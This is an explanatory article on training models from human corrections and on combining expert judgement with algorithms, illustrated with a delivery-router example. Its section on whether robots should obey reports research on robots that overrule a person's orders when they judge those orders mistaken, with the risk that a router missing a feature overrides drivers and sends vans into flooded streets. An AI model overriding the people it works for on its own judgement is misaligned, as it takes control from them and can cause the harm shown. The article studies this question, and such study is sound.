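In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy peaked at 10 to 20 steps, but leakage (references to a solution the model didn't have) kept increasing until the end of the 100 steps shown. In one statistics problem, the model worked out an answer and then wrote that "the reference solution says" the opposite, though its input contained no such solution.

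Yang and colleagues divide the training into two phases. In the first, the model mainly moves towards the averaged teacher, and its reasoning improves. In the second, the model is close to that teacher, and changes specific to each example's solution dominate. The researchers argue that these changes lead the model to associate questions with solutions it can't see.

They predicted leakage whenever the informed teacher influences the direction of training, and they tested this with two restricted versions. Leakage rose in both, but it rose more when the model learned only the teacher's most probable token than when training adjusted only the model's own most probable token.

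The habit of mentioning a reference may have a simpler cause. Every informed teacher has a solution to mention, whatever that solution is, so the averaged teacher mentions one too. A model that copied this average perfectly would pick up the phrase without any second phase. Similarly, a router whose teacher always reads a flood report might learn to cite the report.

Visible leakage of this kind is also too rare to explain most of the lost accuracy. In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted cases in which a model asserted an unsupported answer and built a derivation around it. Averaged over five sizes of Qwen3 model, these cases rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers during standard self-distillation, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. The increase in such cases was 0.24 percentage points, far smaller than the drop in accuracy of more than 6 points.

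Robert and Qader describe a more likely cause. A teacher model that has the solution can reach it without expressing uncertainty, so it gives low scores to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The model being trained needs those words because it looks for another approach at those points. According to the review, one group found losses of up to 17% in models trained to reason at length, although the same information helped models trained to follow instructions. Another group found that self-distillation lowered a model's chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. Measuring only single attempts would have missed this loss, because the success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%.

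### Letting outcomes set the direction

The repair that Yang and colleagues propose, RLSD, gives the informed teacher a smaller job. The model writes eight answers to a question, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Each answer gets a score:

A = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Ordinary reinforcement learning applies this score equally to every token in the answer. RLSD multiplies it by a weight for each token, based on the ratio of the token's probability under the informed copy to its probability under the model. Tokens that are more probable under the copy get more credit in a right answer, and tokens that are less probable under it get more blame in a wrong one. The weight is always positive, so the copy cannot turn credit into blame.

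Limits on the weight keep the teacher's influence small. At the start of training, a token in one of the two right answers gets between 1.56 and 1.91, within 10% of 1.73. The influence falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, and the rest of training is ordinary reinforcement learning.

On five tests of reasoning about images, the model averaged 51.5% before training, 52.5% after standard self-distillation, 53.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.2% after RLSD. The gain from RLSD is surprisingly large for such a slight adjustment, and it comes from a single model, so it needs to be replicated.

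For the router, the outcome would be the delivery time, so with RLSD, as with ADVISOR, the router would have to send vans into the water to learn from it. Many corrections of chatbots have no outcome that a program can check. For example, no program can mark an email as right or wrong for the person who asked for it.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, need no such marks to limit leakage. Their method trains the model towards a mixture of the two sets of probabilities:

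target ∝ teacher^(1−α) × student^α

α rises as teacher and student disagree more, so the model follows the teacher less where the extra information has changed its predictions most. On science questions, the method did better than self-distillation from feedback and ordinary reinforcement learning, and it kept more variety in the answers.

This is sensible for a flood, because the router can't use the message that causes the disagreement. It is less sensible for the user who wanted only YES or NO, because the teacher and student disagree most about the unwanted words, which the model should learn to leave out. A large disagreement can mean that the teacher has information the student could never have, or that the student made an avoidable mistake.

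### Giving teacher and student the same information

Wu and colleagues tested whether the mismatch in information between teacher and student causes the decline. The teacher kept its reference solution, but they also gave the student its own finished answer while it predicted each token of that answer, so both had a complete solution. Late in training, this produced 45% fewer unsupported claims than standard self-distillation, and accuracy was 6.2 points higher. Standard training had lowered accuracy by about the same amount, so the change seems mainly to have prevented damage.

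When the model is in use, it has no finished answer to read either. The full method, DAPD, therefore adds training in which the model sees no extra text. It also uses the model's own answers to guide its predictions of the reference, as well as using the reference to guide its predictions of its own answers. On six tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions, Qwen3-4B averaged 54.5 before training, 55.3 after standard self-distillation and 57.3 after DAPD.

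Most of that improvement may not need privileged information. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the reference solution with a second answer from the model, which could be wrong. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% on the three mathematics tests, versus 65.3% with reference solutions and 62.6% after standard self-distillation.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *DOPD* when both models had the same information. They trained a small model, the student, to match a larger one, the teacher, and gave hints about each problem to one or both. Giving hints to only one model helped briefly, but performance later fell. Giving hints to both prevented the fall, but the final gain was smaller than with no hints.

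The two experiments equalise different things, which may explain the disagreement. In Yu and colleagues' test, the student practised with hints it would not have later. In Wu and colleagues' test, the student read only what it had written itself.

Yu and colleagues' own method compares the larger and smaller models when both have the hints. If the larger model is still much more confident in a token, the gap probably reflects ability, so the method trains the smaller model more strongly on that token than on others. Across eight tests, this raised the smaller model's score from 39.1 to 51.4, compared with 43.9 for plain distillation and 52.8 for the larger model. But when Wu and colleagues ran the same method on Qwen3-4B, the model scored 53.5, down from 54.5 before training. If the teacher in that comparison was a copy of the student, the two would have differed little in ability, and the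 method relies on that difference.

### The kind of information

Yu and colleagues also varied the extra information while keeping their method the same. The table gives the small model's scores on two general tests.

| Extra information | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| The final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| The steps, with the working carried out | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| A short summary of hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
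| The steps to take, without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |

The C-Eval score was 11.8 points higher with the best kind of information than with the worst, while the nine other methods in the paper differed from one another by only 4.9 points. The method still has some effect, because the score with the best hints was only 67.6 when the researchers removed the comparison between the two informed models.

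Robert and Qader report a similar result for models that teach themselves. Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher a critique that kept the correct steps of the student's answer word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. This scored 5.3 points higher than giving the teacher a reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's scores for every token, including those in correct steps, while the critique changed them only where the student had gone wrong.

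Good human corrections often look like that critique, since people tend to point at the fault and leave the rest alone. But messages from the same driver can differ greatly in what a router could learn from them.

| Driver's message | Could the router have known? | What training can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| "You sent me to the bakery after its delivery window" | Yes, the window is in the input | Check delivery windows |
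| "River Street floods at high tide" | Partly, if the input has the tide table | Detour at high tide, as long as the link holds |
| "River Street is under water" | No | How often the street floods |
| "Take the hill road" | No | How often drivers want the detour |

Before training, a company could sort its messages this way by asking whether someone who saw only the original input could have done better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a similar test on chatbot feedback.

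### From mathematics to human corrections

Most of these experiments used mathematics, coding or science problems. Of those described here, only Kleine Buening and colleagues' main experiment used messages from real people. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a model could work it out even if it learns to copy an informed teacher instead. But a model given only an address and an hour can't work out that there is a flood. The mathematics results may therefore apply well to a complaint that the model broke an instruction, but badly to a report of something it couldn't see.

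The findings also conflict. Giving the teacher only the final answer hurt performance in Yu and colleagues' test, but Robert and Qader cite a study of self-distillation in which it made little difference. Their review also describes opposite results on whether self-distillation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Some of this may be chance, since a popular mathematics test has only 30 questions and one question changes a single-run score by more than 3 points. Nearly all the models belong to the Qwen family, whose scores can rise even after training on random rewards.

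Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, studied a task closer to the router's. Their agents served simulated shop customers or operated apps, and the feedback was whatever came back after each action. Showing this feedback to the teacher gave only modest gains. When the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B to predict the feedback from its own action, its success rose by 6.4 points in the shop and 10.7 points with the apps, compared with self-distillation alone.

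Predicting the correction could also help when the model can't see the reason for it. A router trained to predict the driver's reply would learn that one in five proposals of River Street gets the reply "under water", and it would learn this separately from replies about parking or a former landlord. It still couldn't tell which mornings the street floods. But given the 20% flood risk and how bad each mistake would be, it could work out that the hill road is the better guess, and that a one-minute check is better still.

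## Keeping the expert's judgement as an input

Even if nobody can record the flood for the router, a driver at the turn-off to River Street can see it, so the company can ask the driver before choosing the route. The company only needs to know how often the street was flooded when this driver wanted the hill road, not the driver's reason.

A company can do three things when a driver asks for the hill road, and developers often run them together:

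- *Obey.* The van takes the hill road today, and the router stays as it was.
- *Learn a rule.* The company retrains the router, which changes its routes on later mornings.
- *Use the request as evidence.* The router updates its estimate of today's flood risk, then picks the route that is quicker on average. This may not be the route the driver wanted.

A hidden reason is mainly a problem for the second, because tomorrow's input won't contain today's water. The first and third still work, since the driver gives a new answer each morning. In imitation, the model is trained to predict the expert's action A. When the answer is used as evidence, A is an input and the model is trained to predict the outcome Y, so the company needs records of what happened as well as what drivers wanted.

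### Cases that no model can tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, build a prediction method on this idea. They start from a set F of models that a company could realistically use. A group of cases, S, is *indistinguishable* if no model in F predicts the differences in outcome within it:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every f in F

Cov is the covariance, which is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship, and α is a small tolerance. The method then has three steps:

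1. Divide all cases into indistinguishable groups.
2. Within each group, fit a simple formula that predicts Y from the expert's judgement A.
3. For a new case, find its group from X, ask the expert, and apply that group's formula.

Suppose that Y and A both lie between 0 and 1, and that the formula in group k is a straight line, c + bA. For every model f in F, the paper proves that

E[(Y − c − bA)²] + 4 Cov(Y, A)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

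where all the averages are within group k. In words, the line's squared error is lower than that of any available model by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from the tolerance. The proof is short. A model that is almost unrelated to Y within the group can't do much better than predicting the group's average. A line fitted to A improves on the average by Cov(Y, A)² divided by the variance of A, and a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. If the expert's judgement is unrelated to the outcome, b is zero and the method ignores the expert.

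On River Street, all mornings have the same address and hour, so they form one group. Let Y be 1 if the street is flooded and 0 otherwise. The router's best prediction is 0.2 every morning, with a mean squared error of 0.16. The nervous driver turns back on 60 mornings in 100, and the street is flooded on 20 of those 60. The covariance between this driver's decision and Y is 0.08, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.026. With the decision as an input, the fitted prediction is one third when the driver turns back and zero otherwise, and the actual improvement is 0.027.

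The researchers applied the method to detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading computer models as the set F. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the truth, and three other radiologists were the experts. The experts and the models did about equally well overall, but all eight models predicted atelectasis for every patient in a group of 148.

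| Judge, in the group of 148 | Patients with the condition whom the judge identified | Patients without it whom the judge cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

These percentages correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without it. Radiologist 1 correctly cleared 18 patients but missed 17 who had the condition, so a hospital that always followed this radiologist would make almost as many mistakes as one that followed the models. The radiologist's answer is more useful as evidence of how likely a patient is to have the condition. The condition was present in 79% of the patients this radiologist called positive and 49% of those called negative, compared with 72% of the whole group. A hospital could give the patients called negative another test before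 treating them.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the image better and not from information the model lacked. The method doesn't distinguish these two sources of advantage. Radiologists who had also met the patients might add more. However, the experiment used the opinion of other radiologists as the truth, which may favour radiologists over models. The results were similar for two of the other four conditions, and there were too few data to tell for the remaining two.

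In a second test, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. Models made the same prediction from 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best group of guessers was right 67.3% of the time and the fitted model 72.2%, but the human guesses still helped to predict the outcome in every set of photographs that simple decision trees could not distinguish.

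Alur, Raghavan and Shah assume that conditions stay the same and that predictions don't affect the outcome. Finding the groups is easy for a short list of models, because a developer can put together the cases on which the models agree, but it can be hard for a large, flexible class of models.

### Handing over the decision

*Learning to defer* trains a system to decide which cases to pass to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the version with human experts to work by Madras and co-workers in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together, a classifier that predicts the outcome and a *rejector* that decides who answers. If every mistake costs the same, the best rule is to defer when

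maxᵧ P(Y = y | X = x) ≤ P(A = Y | X = x)

The left side is the chance that the classifier's best guess is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right. If there is a penalty for consulting the expert, the expert's advantage must be at least as large as that penalty. The rejector's only input is X, so it can learn when an expert is likely to know more without learning what the expert knows.

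With only the address and the hour, the router's best guess is "dry", which is right on 80% of mornings. The driver who sees the water is always right, so the router should defer to the driver. If the router also has the tide table, it should defer only at high tide, as long as floods happen only then.

If the company counted all mistakes equally, it would rule out the nervous driver, who is right about the water on only 60 mornings in 100. But following this driver still loses less time than following the router's best rule, so a company that measured minutes lost would defer to the driver every time.

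Training the two functions together lets the classifier specialise in cases the expert handles badly. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line, and the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does poorly on each. Joint training fits it to the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. This is efficient while the expert is present, but the classifier will do poorly on the larger group if the expert is away.

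Newer systems also choose what to show the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a policy that picks an expert and an extra source of information together, and includes a penalty for using each. A dispatcher might need the traffic camera picture to give a useful answer, while a driver at the turn-off would not.

### What an intended action reveals

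Deferring makes the expert's answer final, but the action a person intends to take can be informative even when it is wrong. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that a person's choice is evidence about whatever hidden facts influenced it.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with a dishonest casino that has two slot machines. The casino has noticed that gamblers choose between them based on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking, and it sets the odds to exploit this. The four situations below are equally common.

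| Situation | Gambler's natural choice | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, no blinking | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. When an inspector assigns machines at random, both pay out 30% of the time. The machines have equal win rates in both cases, so a learner that compares them cannot find a better one. But a gambler who notices an inclination towards one machine and plays the other wins 45% of the time, without knowing how the casino sets the odds.

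In simulations of 1,000 plays, an ordinary learning program won about 150 fewer times than a player who knew everything. A program that also received the gambler's intended choice won about 11 fewer times than that player, and one that received the intended choice and started with the records of ordinary gamblers won about 1 fewer.

*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2022) develops the idea for medicine. Its *superoptimal* rule chooses a treatment based on the patient's recorded data and the treatment the doctor intends. Before the algorithm assigns a treatment, someone asks the doctor, "if you were to choose, would you transfer the patient to an ICU?" For each kind of patient, the best rule is to follow the doctor, ignore the doctor, or do the opposite of what the doctor intends. All three can occur on River Street, depending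 on the driver.

| Driver | Flooded when the driver wants the hill road | Flooded when the driver wants River Street | Best rule | Minutes added if the driver decides | Minutes added by the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the water | 100% | 0% | Follow the driver | 2 | 2 |
| Turns back at every puddle | 33% | 0% | Follow the driver | 6 | 6 |
| Avoids a landlord on half the mornings, wet or dry | 20% | 20% | Always take the hill road | 11 | 10 |
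| Misreads the tide table and takes the hill road on 20 dry mornings in 100 | 0% | 25% | Do the opposite | 14 | 8 |

A router that could use a driver's judgement only by deferring to it would never use the last driver, because always taking the hill road adds 10 minutes and this driver's choices add 14. If the router instead treats the same driver's answers as evidence, they save 2 minutes a morning.

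With the true probabilities, a superoptimal rule can't do worse on average than either the doctor alone or the best rule based on the recorded data, because it could always copy one of them. The difficulty is estimating what would have happened if people had acted against their intentions. Stensrud and colleagues use an identity for this. For two actions, a and a′,

E(Yᵃ | A = a′) = [E(Yᵃ) − E(Y | A = a) · P(A = a)] / P(A = a′)

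Here Yᵃ is the outcome under action a, whatever the person intended. Suppose a company knows that sending every van along River Street would add 12 minutes on average. In its log, River Street adds nothing on the 80% of mornings when drivers choose it. On the other 20%, it would therefore have added (12 − 0 × 0.8)/0.2 = 60 minutes, a delay that never appears in the log because drivers avoid it.

The 12 minutes must come from somewhere else, such as an experiment that assigns routes at random. Nobody would have to record the drivers' intentions, but the experiment would send vans into floodwater. The company doesn't need the exact figure, though. It only has to be confident that sending everyone along River Street would average more than the drivers' own 2 minutes, because the same algebra shows that a request for the hill road is then worth following. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2025),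 in *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes*, study decisions of this kind, in which the data give a range for an effect instead of a single value.

Stensrud and colleagues tried the method on data about 13,011 deteriorating patients in 48 British hospitals. The decision was whether to admit a patient to intensive care within four hours. They used the number of occupied beds as an instrument, because it affects admission and, they assume, affects survival only through admission.

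| Rule | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 86% | 85–86% |
| Best rule from age, sex and an organ-failure score | 93% | 40–100% |
| The same data plus the doctor's intention | 97% | 77–100% |
| The same, plus bed occupancy | 98% | 77–100% |

The order of the estimates fits the theory, but the intervals are far too wide to show that any of the three rules would beat the doctors. Bed occupancy can help because it changes what the doctor's answer means. If doctors admit everyone on quiet days and only the most severely ill on busy days, a decision to admit is much stronger evidence of danger on a busy day than on a quiet one.

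When the best rule is to do the opposite of what the expert chooses, a company should find out why before automating it. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who noticed that women sent to an elite maternity ward died more often of fever. Sending them elsewhere would have saved lives, but the deaths occurred because doctors came to the ward from autopsies with unwashed hands, so handwashing was a better remedy. Similarly, the company should teach the driver who misreads the tide table to read it correctly.

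### Asking only for what the algorithm lacks

The wording of the question affects how useful the answer is. A company could ask a driver how long the round will take. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking instead how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm doesn't use, which they call the *private information adjustment*.

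To give a full forecast, the driver has to account for distances and parcel counts, which the router already handles well and people handle inconsistently. The driver's errors then mix with what they know about the flood, and the router can't separate the two. The driver can give an adjustment without working through the distances and parcel counts.

Suppose hidden conditions change the length of a round by about 10 minutes either way, and the router predicts everything else correctly. The driver makes random errors of about 10 minutes in handling the known facts and 5 minutes in judging the hidden conditions. If the router makes the best use of each answer, its typical error is 7.5 minutes with the driver's full forecast and 4.5 minutes with the adjustment. If the driver made no random errors in handling the known facts, the router's typical error would be 4.5 minutes with either answer.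 If those errors stayed at 10 minutes but the driver's errors about hidden conditions rose to 20, the router's typical error would be 9.1 minutes with the full forecast and 8.9 with the adjustment, so the choice of question would hardly matter.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proved this pattern in simplified models, and their controlled experiments with students and online workers supported it. Experienced specialists may be more consistent than these participants and so gain less from the change of question. People also need to know what the algorithm already uses. A driver who doesn't realise that the router has the tide table might add 20 minutes for high water that the router has already counted.

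### A constant weight on the algorithm

In many companies, a person sees the algorithm's prediction and then makes the final one. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) finds that people tend to average the algorithm's prediction with their own, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. The paper calls this *naïve advice weighting*.

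For example, suppose the router predicts that River Street will add 12 minutes, and the driver always gives the router's prediction and their own estimate equal weight. On a morning when the driver has seen the water and expects 60 minutes, the average is 36, which is far too low. On a morning when the driver hasn't seen the street and guesses 30, the average is 21, which is a worse forecast than the router's 12. The router's prediction should get less than half the weight in the first case and more than half in the second.

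In the first of three online experiments, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing the algorithm's predictions. Naïve weighting raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, participants learned which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25%. In the third, steering participants away from averaging and towards changing the prediction only on the basis of their private information reduced error by 34%. That instruction is close to a request for the private information adjustment, so two separate lines of experiment support asking this kind of question.

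Specialists can make similar mistakes. The 2023 version of Agarwal and colleagues' radiology study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), reports that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction and failed to allow for the overlap between its information and their own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues model the second mistake, called *correlation neglect*, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). For example, a driver who has read the tide table may treat a router's warning as new evidence, even though the router uses the same table, and so count the tide twice.

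Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. This supports deferral, but it is not evidence against collecting the radiologist's judgement separately and combining it with the AI's prediction using a fitted formula.

### Obedience when the robot lacks a feature

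If nobody has fitted such a formula, the router still has to decide whether to obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's goals from all the orders so far and does what best serves them. The paper measures the second robot's *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it gets over following the order.

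If the robot's model of the person is right, the advantage is never negative on average. A person who makes mistakes will sometimes give poor orders, and the robot can use earlier orders to recognise the poor ones. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes.

This result depends on the robot having the right features. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of those features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

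The router whose only inputs were travel time and bends had this problem, since neither could explain a request for the hill road. If it acted on its own estimate of the driver's goals, it would treat the request as a mistake and send the van into the water.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot always obeys. After each order, it finds the goal that best fits that order alone, ignoring earlier ones. If the robot has the right features, the order should nearly always be the best action for that goal. If it often isn't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should continue to obey. This test is similar to the check based on β, which estimates how well any known goal explains a correction, but simpler. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' results after the trial.

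Ten mornings would be a short trial on River Street. There is an 11% chance that none of them would be flooded, in which case the router would pass the test and begin to overrule drivers before the first flood. The simulations also assumed that people know their own goals and make only random errors. A router that follows drivers' corrections because it lacks a feature will also follow those of a driver who misreads the tide table, so the company still needs to record outcomes.

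### Time, absence and drift towards the machine

The company pays for a river gauge once, but asking the driver takes time every morning. The answer is also useful only if the driver knows about the water when asked. A request for the hill road made at the depot, before anyone has seen the street, is no evidence about the water. The company would do better to ask drivers at the turn-off, or to ask the first one who gets there and pass the answer to the others.

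The formula is also specific to one expert. Suppose the company pools the records of the driver who sees the water and the one who misreads the tide table, and each drives half the mornings. The pooled records show a 50% flood risk after a request for the hill road and 12.5% after a request for River Street. The best single rule is then to follow both drivers' requests, which averages 8 minutes, while separate rules would average 5. A new driver has no record, and on some mornings nobody will answer. The router therefore needs a rule for a missing answer, which in the River Street example is to take the hill road.

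People may also start to agree with the machine, which is a harder problem. Suppose the router displays "River Street" before the driver answers, and the driver accepts it on half of the flooded mornings. The average delay rises from 2 minutes to 7. If the driver accepts it on 80% of flooded mornings, the street is flooded on one in six of the mornings when the driver accepts River Street, and the driver's answers no longer save any time compared with always taking the hill road. The company might not notice, because fewer corrections look like a sign that the router has improved.

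Asking before showing the recommendation avoids most of this, but drivers will still learn what the router usually suggests. Stensrud and colleagues warn that people may also state different intentions once they know an algorithm uses their answers, and the paper's guarantee then no longer holds. One of their suggestions is to show the doctor what the algorithm would recommend for each possible intention, so the doctor needn't reveal one. But the doctor then makes the final choice, which the guarantee doesn't cover either.

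Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that people asked what they would do have little reason to think about it if an algorithm makes the decision anyway. Their answers may become even less reliable after the algorithm has overruled them several times. For a series of decisions, the paper proposes an *initiation regime*, in which the person makes real decisions until the algorithm calculates that it would do better to take over. The algorithm then makes all later decisions, using the person's earlier choices as evidence but no new input from them.

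On a delivery round, the driver might choose the first few streets and the router the rest. The router would infer from two detours near the river that the water is high. In theory, the best rule that uses the driver's choices this way does at least as well as either the driver or the router alone, though a rule estimated from limited data might not. Few existing datasets could be used to test this. The paper's main example is a trial of back pain treatments with 630 patients, which assigned treatments twice, three months apart, but didn't record what the physicians would have recommended.
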